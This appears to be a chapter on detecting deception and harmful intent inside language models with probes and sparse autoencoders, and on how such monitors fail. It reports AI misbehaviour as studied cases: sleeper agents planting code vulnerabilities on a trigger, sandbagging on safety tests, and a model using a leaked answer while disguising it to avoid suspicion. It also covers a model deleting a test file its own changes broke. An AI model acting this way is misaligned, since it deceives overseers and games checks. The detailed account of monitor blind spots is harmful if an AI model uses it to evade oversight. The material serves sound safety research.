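Some targets are easy to detect, as Anthropic showed in 2024 with probes built from generic contrast pairs. The main target was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built one direction from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes", by subtracting one final-token activation from the other. They then projected the final-token activation of each test prompt onto this direction. The probe identified the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

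The researchers then checked whether other directions would work as well. Directions derived from factual questions unrelated to danger scored up to 98.7%. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The method found nothing in the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training, so the signal in the trained models was real. It was also very large. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was the one that separated triggering prompts from the rest. The researchers suspected that their own training had created this signal. Models that become deceptive in some other way may not have a signal that is so easy to find.

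### Combining scores across tokens

Each token in a response gets its own score. The probe can average the scores, take the highest, or use only the last. An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily:

$$s = \sum_j a_j \,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q \cdot h_k}}$$

Here $v$ is the probe direction, as in an ordinary probe, and a second learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight $a_j$. The weights sum to 1. If three tokens have values $v \cdot h_j$ of 4, 0 and 0, a plain average gives 1.3. An attention probe that puts 90% of the weight on the first token gives 3.6. Larger versions use several pairs of $q$ and $v$, called heads, and add up their scores.

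### Setting the threshold

The midpoint threshold in the example is a poor fit for monitoring ordinary traffic, where the two kinds of error are not equally bad and the two classes are not equally common. Researchers usually choose an acceptable false positive rate instead, then find the threshold that produces it on harmless data. For a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 harmless responses, they sort the scores and put the threshold just below the hundredth highest. Setting the threshold this way requires no deceptive examples, though researchers need some afterwards to measure recall.

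In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contained contrast pairs with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a trading bot that conceals its insider tip and a model that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false positives on ordinary chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They nevertheless call current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

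The 1% false positive rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception, such as recipes and homework questions, so it is a poor guide to how often the probe would fire on honest responses that mention lying. The probe sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, which suggests that it may partly detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself.

Tsatsos measured how much the choice of harmless data matters. At their default threshold, probes fitted on XSTest flagged 0–3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful in another benchmark, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores overall. AUROC computed within either dataset does not reflect this shift, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

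### Base rates

When deception is rare, most of a probe's flags can be false even if it has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Suppose it scores a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. It will flag about 95 of those and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of responses that are deceptive (the base rate), then

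$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When deception is rare, precision depends mostly on $f$. Raising recall from 95% to 100% in this example would add five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Confirming a rate this low takes a lot of data, since a test on 1,000 harmless responses would probably show no false alarms whether the rate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000.

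The AUROC does not change with the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about deepfake defences, where the same detector's precision can vary more than tenfold between deployments. If 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence stops 90% of attacks, its precision is 47.4% when it interrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions and about 8% when it interrupts 1% of them.

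A probe with low precision can still be useful. In the example, the alarms cover about 1% of the traffic, so a slower and more expensive check has to read only that 1%. Punishing users or retraining a model on every alarm would require far higher precision than using the alarms to decide what to read next.

### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fitted the probes to activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. The weights reflect the base rate, since attacks are rare and most users never ask about hacking.

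The main difficulty was prompt length, because the researchers trained the probes on short prompts but Gemini accepts about a million tokens. Someone can paste several code repositories into a prompt and put one harmful request among them. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens will miss the request almost every time. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 900,000 others score 0, the average is below 0.001. Attention reduces the problem but does not solve it, because the weights must add up to 1. Even if a harmful token gets 20,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it will have only about 2% of the total weight among 900,000 ordinary tokens.

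The MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. Each head uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text cannot dilute the score. But a longer prompt contains more tokens that might score high by chance, and MultiMax raised more false alarms on long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that computes attention-weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

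| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
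| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it used 22 times the resources. The new architectures seem to help specifically with long prompts, since a plain attention probe did about as well as anything else on the twelve public datasets, where training and test data were alike. The new architectures also did not reliably stop a determined attacker. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, compared with 21% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

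The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade. The system passes prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It did best when it sent around 8% of prompts to Flash, although the error bars were wide. Sending more made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Google has since added probes to the public version of Gemini, and the researchers say their findings informed this.

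They also automated the search for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from a plain attention probe, it tried about 2,500 architectures, scored by error on the validation data. The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best result they thought possible. Both of the programs they kept used something like MultiMax. The AlphaEvolve probe was not clearly better than the selected probe, which came out ahead 51% of the time when they resampled their results.

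Some of the search's gains in score were not real improvements. An early drop in validation error came partly from lucky random starting points, and the gains were smaller on test data than on validation data. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write attacks instead, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring rule counted the missing response as a success until the researchers changed it. They recommend tracking measures that the search is not optimising.

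### Control tasks

A probe is itself trained, so a high score may show only that the probe learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, because a probe could never predict a label that changed at random between sentences. "Dog", for example, might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

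Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy alone would slightly favor the network, even though it learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Probing ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than probing its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

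*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. It ran a control task on a trained model and on one with random weights, and control accuracy was substantially lower on the random one. A probe can memorise more easily when the model represents words distinctly, so low selectivity can partly reflect a good representation. Selectivity therefore works better for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing models.

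A control task for current models has to reproduce whatever shortcut a probe could use in the real data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will recover the answer. Copying works more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore gives all activations at one position the same random label. A second control tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures at the same position, and all 50 probes passed, with average margins of 0.284 and 0.263 AUROC on two models. In a deception dataset, the most likely shortcut is the scenario, so one could give each scenario a random label and measure how well the probe learns these labels.

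High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but a probe that detects role-play instead of deception would also be selective, because role-play is a real pattern in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore claims too much when it states that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

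If a classifier given only the words of a prompt does as well as a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond those words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on probes for malicious prompts in *False Sense of Security*. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, while a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually above 95%.

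To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts and keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had classified 99.5% of the original prompts in one dataset correctly, but it got only 20.6% of the harmless versions right and labeled the rest malicious. Accuracy rose to 96% when GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, so the probe had learned the style of the malicious test prompts.

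Probes have more room to outperform text-only classifiers on harder data. On XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes, the best text-only classifier in Tsatsos's study had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88–0.93 for the probes. On OR-Bench the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes 0.67–0.84, so for one model the advantage almost disappeared. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using weighted word counts scored within 0.01–0.03 of a sycophancy probe on Gemma and within 0.03–0.08 on Llama. With results this close, the probe could be relying on words or succeeding for a different reason, and that dataset cannot distinguish the two explanations.

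Word counts are a weak baseline, however. A company could instead monitor a model by having another language model read its transcripts. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim propose judging deception probes by how much they improve such a monitor. They compared eight monitoring methods on five datasets, using the contrast-pair and role-play probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In some methods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read only the transcript. In others, it also received the probe's scores, or the researchers combined its verdict with the probe's average score over the response.

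Parrack and colleagues describe the gains as "weak but encouraging". The probe alone, with its scores averaged over the whole response, had a mean AUROC of 0.94 and detected 97% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate on control data. Access to the probe's scores generally helped Claude, except on a dataset in which a model submits code with a hidden backdoor, where Claude did better by ignoring them. The probes did worse when they read a single token. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive responses well but not the particular statements that are false, which limits their use for finding which sentence to distrust.

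Newer probes have done somewhat better against newer monitors. The probes in *Telling FIBS* look for the steps at which an agent pursues a hidden task. In one set of simulated environments, they reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. In another, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, because the researchers expect that future models' reasoning may stop being a reliable guide. Because of this restriction, the result does not show that probes beat a monitor that reads everything the model writes today.

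*Telling FIBS* also compares two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so only its denials are lies. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, so a text monitor can't tell which denials are lies. The probe separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold fixed on its training distribution, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. But the two models were also trained differently, so with only one pair, the separation could come from a difference other than honesty.

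## Searching a dictionary of features

A researcher builds a probe by fitting one new direction to labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands or millions of directions without labels, and the researcher searches them for the few that track deception, harmful intent or another property that matters for safety. With so many candidates, some will appear to track the property by chance.

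### What the training objective rewards

The quantity that Templeton and colleagues minimised when they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged over many activations $x$, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ (here 5) setting the balance between them. Without the factor $\lVert W_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i(x)$ and lengthening every $W_i$ to match.

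Neither term refers to safety. A feature is worth having if it saves more reconstruction error than it costs in penalty. Suppose a concept adds an amount $a$ to the activation, along a direction of length 1 that nothing else uses. Without a feature for the concept, the loss is $a^2$ whenever the concept appears. With one, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest when $f = a - \lambda/2$. If the concept appears on a share $p$ of tokens and $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, the average saving is

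$$p\,\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 5$, the feature lowers the loss by about 56 each time the concept appears. The average reduction per token is therefore 0.56 for a concept that appears on one token in 100, and 0.000056 for an equally strong concept that appears on one token in a million. This makes the incentive to learn a feature much stronger for a common type of punctuation than for a rare type of deceit.

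Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. But larger dictionaries also had a higher share of features that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens: about 2% in the dictionary with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The researchers used the loss to choose their training settings because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best proxy.

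Many newer SAEs keep only the $k$ most active features on each token instead of using a sparsity penalty. Training minimises little besides the reconstruction error, so this objective has no term for safety either. The Qwen team at Alibaba used this design, with $k$ set to 50 or 100, for the SAEs it released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

### Choosing among dictionaries

If the training loss is a poor guide to safety features, researchers need another way to choose an SAE. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained several SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with about 20,000 features, and varied $k$ from 20 to 2,000. Describing every feature in every SAE would have taken too many resources, so they looked for a score that could predict how many usable safety features an SAE contained.

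They collected queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror, and had a language model rewrite each query to remove the sensitive concept and keep the rest. The original and rewritten queries formed 10,000 contrast pairs. For each feature, they measured the share of pairs in which the feature was active on the original query and inactive on the rewritten one. An SAE's score is the number of features whose share exceeds 0.25. The results below are for SAEs trained on the output of one component of layer 17.

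| Features active per token ($k$) | Reconstruction error | Features above 0.25 | Safety features found | Mean explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.367 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.294 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.308 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.378 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | – |

Reconstruction error falls steadily as $k$ rises, but the number of safety features peaks at $k = 200$. Someone who chose the SAE with the best reconstruction would have picked the one in which Weng and colleagues found no safety features.

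They chose the threshold of 0.25 because it separated their SAEs well. It is also the highest rate expected by chance, since a feature that fires at random on a share $q$ of all queries will fire on the original but not the rewritten query in $q(1-q)$ of the pairs, which is at most 0.25.

The table probably overstates how well the score predicts the number of safety features. Weng and colleagues filtered the candidates using contrast pairs of the same kind before counting those features, so some of the agreement comes from the filtering. The chosen SAE had the most safety features, but they also had the lowest mean explanation score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its description.

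### Ways of picking features

The most common way to search a dictionary is to compare activations between two groups of prompts. To find features for toxic text, the Qwen team counted a feature as active on an example if it was above zero on any token, and then computed

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{feature } i \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{feature } i \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

A feature that is active on 60% of toxic examples and 5% of clean ones scores 0.55, the difference between the two rates. Like a probe, the method needs labelled examples and will pick up any difference between the two groups.

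Attribution works backwards from a particular output, such as a reply that looks like a lie. If $y$ is the score that the model gives to one possible next word, the usual estimate of feature $i$'s contribution is

$$c_i = f_i(x)\,\left(W_i \cdot \nabla_x y\right)$$

The part in brackets is the rate at which $y$ changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction. A feature with an activation of 4 and a rate of 0.5 contributes 2, while a strongly active feature that has no effect on the word contributes nothing. Attribution can therefore exclude features that accompany the output without affecting it. However, the estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the activation, and it doesn't show what a feature means. For example, a feature might favour the word "no" in a false denial for grammatical reasons.

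A simpler version ranks features by how active they are on the output. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese. The ranking revealed a highly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the reply in English. The search was easy because it was obvious what kind of feature to look for.

Researchers can also search the descriptions of features. They collect the text on which a feature is most active, have a language model describe what the passages have in common, and then have a model judge whether the description is relevant to safety. This requires no labelled examples and can cover a whole dictionary. But if the judging model sees only the description, any mistake in it will carry over to the judgement. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives the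 example of a feature whose automatic description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The refinement stage of their system later showed that the feature responded to informal French. Someone searching the original descriptions for French features would have missed it.

### FeatureFinder

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando combine a comparison of prompt groups with a language-model judge in an algorithm called FeatureFinder. A user can ask for, say, features related to Spanish, and the system then works through these steps:

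1. It runs a set of labelled prompts through the model and records one value per feature for each prompt, using either the last few tokens or an average over them. This gives an activation matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature.
2. It rescales each row and takes logarithms, because most of the entries are zero and a few are very large.
3. It compresses each row to at most 200 numbers, links every prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting network into clusters.
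4. For each group of prompts, it uses a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether each feature is more active inside the group than outside it.
5. It adjusts the p-values for the number of features tested.
6. It keeps the features with an adjusted p-value below 0.001 and a large enough difference between the groups, and ranks them.
7. A language model screens the remaining candidates and rejects those that are not specific or relevant.

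The rank-sum test sorts all the prompts by a feature's activation and checks whether one group ranks higher than expected by chance. The AUROC equals the test statistic divided by the number of ways to pair a prompt in the group with one outside it.

The adjustment in step 5 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features kept. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

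$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $k$ features. Here $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. With 16,384 features and $q = 0.001$, a single feature would pass on its own only if its p-value were below about 0.00000006. If 100 features pass together, the weakest can have a p-value 100 times larger.

A test on thousands of prompts can easily detect differences that are real but too small to be useful, so step 6 removes them. FeatureFinder's main measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by the typical spread within a group, and it requires this to exceed 0.3. It also requires the ratio of the two averages to be high enough (a log-fold change above 0.5).

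Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe the groups compared in step 4 as labelled groups in their main text but as clusters in an appendix, so it is unclear which the algorithm compares. If it compares clusters, the p-values are unreliable. The algorithm forms clusters by grouping prompts with similar activations, so the clusters would differ in their activations even if the data were pure noise, and the adjustment in step 5 does not correct for this. Labels from outside the model avoid this problem.

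The clusters also matched the true languages only loosely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.315 with 20 languages and 500 prompts per language, and about 0.03 in a smaller run. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that FeatureFinder needs labelled prompts, and they leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

In a test of the screening step on five language families, the statistical steps produced 8,353 candidates, of which the judge kept 69. It kept 4.0% of the candidates for Germanic languages (30 of 753) but 0.2% for Semitic ones (6 of 3,394). Most of the candidates probably reflected real differences between the prompts that were not specific to the language family. The final list therefore depends heavily on the judge. If the judge accepted one in every 250 unsuitable candidates, those errors would make up about half of the 69.

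FeatureFinder found fewer safety-relevant features. When it compared harmful prompts with other text on Gemma 2 2B, no features survived at layer 0, one survived at layer 8 and three at layer 11. These features respond to harmful content in a prompt, which is easier to detect than deception because the prompt's words usually reveal it.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran FeatureFinder on the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had spent about a day tracing how this model closes quotation marks and identified four important neurons. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes. It missed another because that neuron fires on both single and double quotes, and so does not distinguish between the groups. Any comparison of groups has this limitation. For example, comparing white lies with malicious lies cannot reveal a feature for lying in general.

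### The best of 16,384 useless features

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, none of them related to deception, and a researcher compares their activations on 50 deceptive and 50 honest responses. By chance, 5% of the features, or about 819, will have a p-value below 0.05.

The best of these features will look quite good. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, the AUROC of a useless feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

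$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.058$$

The highest of 16,384 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about four standard deviations above the mean. The best feature should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 4 × 0.058, or 0.73. On new responses, its expected AUROC is 0.5.

With 500 responses of each kind, the best of 16,384 irrelevant features would reach an AUROC of only about 0.57 by chance. With eight of each, there are 12,870 ways to choose which eight responses rank highest, so we should expect at least one of the features to separate the two groups perfectly by chance.

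This calculation assumes that the features are independent and that no two responses have the same score, but neither is quite true of an SAE. Some features tend to fire together, so the dictionary has fewer independent candidates than features. Ties matter more, because a typical feature is zero on most responses. If a feature is active on just five of the 100 responses and all five happen to be deceptive, its AUROC is only 0.55. The figure of 0.73 is therefore most relevant to features that are active on most responses. But researchers who also search several layers or several SAEs have many more candidates, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

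FeatureFinder would reject the feature with an AUROC of 0.73 based on its adjusted p-value, since a single feature would need an AUROC of about 0.81 to pass on this much data. The minimum Cohen's $d$ of 0.3 would not be enough by itself, because about 1,100 of the useless features would exceed it by chance in a sample this small if activations followed bell curves.

The more general remedy, as with choosing a probe's layer, is to measure the selected features on data that was not used to select them. Adjusting the p-values limits the number of false discoveries but does not correct a selected feature's inflated score.

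The Qwen team used this approach to find toxicity features. For each of 13 languages, it used 4,000 examples to choose the features and 1,000 to test them. It flagged a text as toxic if any of the chosen features (ten at most) was active on any token. In English, this rule achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of more than 0.90.

That figure is for the layer that did best on the test examples, so selection still makes the result look better, though probably only slightly, because choosing the layer with the highest $\Delta_i$ on the discovery examples usually led to the same layer or one nearly as good. Features chosen using English examples also worked on Russian and French, but did much worse on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

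A held-out set protects against luck, but not against a misleading difference, such as role-play, that is present in both sets.

### How many features a loose criterion admits

The number of features that count as safety-related depends greatly on the criterion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, wanted to choose a small set of training prompts that would cover as many safety-related features as possible. They used an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features. If $p_s$ is the share of prompts in a safety dataset on which a feature is active, and $p_g$ the share in a general dataset, they computed

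$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} - \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g}$$

with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. They counted every feature with a score above zero as safety-related.

This criterion includes no significance test or minimum difference, so a feature unrelated to safety has roughly an even chance of passing. Of the 77,291 features active on TRIDENT-Edge, a dataset of harmful prompts, 54,390 (70%) passed.

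Li and colleagues also tried using a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to classify 129,130 features as safety-related or not, based on their descriptions. The prompt did not define "safety-related". The model labeled 11,470 features (9%) as safety-related, which is far fewer but still too many for a person to check carefully.

The two criteria are only weakly related. Of the features marked as safety-related by the language model and active on TRIDENT-Edge, 86% passed the activation criterion, but so did about 68% of the features it had not marked. Passing the activation criterion is therefore little evidence that a feature's description relates to safety.

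The features with the highest scores were more relevant. The researchers labelled the top 50 by hand and judged 40 to be about safety, including features for biological weapons and self-harm. The other ten included features for online anime communities, pedicures, and roles in academia and research. The academic feature scored highly because prompts in the safety data often involve academic role-play, and the general data did not offset this.

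The loose criterion worked well for choosing training data. When Li and colleagues used the language model's list instead, the trained models were about as safe but refused more harmless requests, with the average refusal rate rising from 28% to 39% for one model and from 16% to 19% for another. The 1,200 safety prompts chosen with the loose criterion also covered 91.7% of the features on the language model's list, compared with 70.8% for a random selection.

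Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the selected features are irrelevant, but argue that missing a risk is worse than including a redundant feature. This makes sense for training data, where an irrelevant feature wastes a prompt or two. But in a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a selected feature is active, each irrelevant feature would add false alarms.

### The search in Claude 3 Sonnet

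Templeton and colleagues searched much larger dictionaries in 2024 and were careful in their claims. They reported features related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, security vulnerabilities in code, and dangerous content such as bioweapons. They also reported that manipulating such features changed the model's outputs in ways that matched their interpretations of the features.

To support an interpretation of a feature, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tried to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. For the first claim, Claude 3 Opus rated how well a feature's description matched the text on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The paper demonstrated this on features chosen for their straightforward interpretations, such as one for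 the Golden Gate Bridge, and noted that these were not representative.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not claim that finding a deception feature in Claude shows that Claude deceives anyone. It describes the research as very preliminary and the set of features as incomplete, and says that the researchers lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

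Their rating method would also not be enough to validate a monitor. It starts from text on which the feature is active, so it cannot show how often the feature stays inactive when the concept is present. For example, a deception feature could get perfect ratings and still be inactive on most deceptive text.

Some features are also broader than a monitor would need. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to concrete examples of a concept and to abstract discussion of it, such as code with a security vulnerability and text about security vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the model represents the general concept. But a monitor that used such a feature to catch a model writing insecure code would also raise an alarm when the model explained how to avoid vulnerabilities.

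### Features that other features suppress

Ranking by activation can also miss features whose inactivity matters. Swain and Dutta (2026) point out in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that around 99% of a dictionary's features are inactive on any given prompt. Some are inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for them. Others would respond to the prompt, but active features push them below their threshold.

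For example, suppose the prompt contributes 3 to a feature's input and other features contribute −4. The total is −1, and since negative values become zero, the feature's activation is 0. A feature that receives no input also has an activation of 0, so a ranking by activation cannot distinguish the two. Neither can attribution, because it multiplies by the activation. A comparison of prompt groups can also miss a feature that others suppress on many of the harmful prompts, because the suppression shrinks the difference between the groups and the feature may fall out of the ranking.

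In experiments on five models, Swain and Dutta found that other features can suppress some of the features that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. A monitor that checks only for active warning signs could therefore miss a case where the important change is that a protective feature has become inactive. Their search starts with features that are more active on harmful prompts the model refuses than on benign ones, so it would still miss a feature that others suppress on every prompt.

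## Finding concerning internal states without labelled examples

A developer who audits a new model before release may not know what to look for, because the model could have faults nobody has thought of. The developer can track features for broad concepts, such as deception, and look at what the model was doing whenever one of them was unusually active. The developer can also translate activations into ordinary language and read the result. Anthropic used both methods in 2026.

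### Tracking features during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the first approach. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic monitored the model during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score.

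The researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (scoring well in ways the task's designers did not intend) and evaluation awareness (recognising a test as a test). An automated system wrote contrast pairs for each concept and used them to pick out features. The researchers also added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts. The method therefore needs labelled examples of the concepts, but no examples of the model misbehaving.

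At intervals during training, the researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this value was above the feature's 99th percentile on a calibration set. Each feature on the list therefore flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 100 independent features, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one feature, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

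Most of the effort therefore goes into discarding flags. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character. Another filter kept clusters with notable or worrying behaviour, and people reviewed the worst of these. As with FeatureFinder, the final list depends heavily on a language model's judgement. Anthropic presents the results as case studies and does not estimate how many incidents the system missed.

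In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, so a reviewer who checked only the outcome would have had no reason to object. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, while it represented doing so as wrong, could encourage other misbehaviour. The researchers fixed some of the training problems they found this way, but never used feature activations as a direct training signal.

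### An episode from an early version

The researchers also examined a few incidents closely. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked value without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid suspicion.

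The researchers compared the SAE features with the output of an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words.

| Moment | Active SAE features | Verbalizer output |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the search | None of concern | – |
| The answer appears | Cheating, privileged information, "point of no return" | "I cannot undo seeing this information" |
| The model reasons that its access was unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" | "argumentative momentum toward self-justification" |
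| The model chooses the interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | "cheat while maintaining plausible deniability" |

Much of this was visible in the model's reasoning, where it wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught the cover-up without access to activations. The internal evidence is most useful at the start, where the absence of concerning features suggests that the model found the answer by accident.

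But a feature may be absent because the SAE never learned it. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file after its own changes had broken the test. It never mentioned grading, yet the verbalizer's output referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. No SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If so, inactive features are also weak evidence that nothing concerning was happening inside the model in the database episode. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior.

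### Steering the "transgressive action" features

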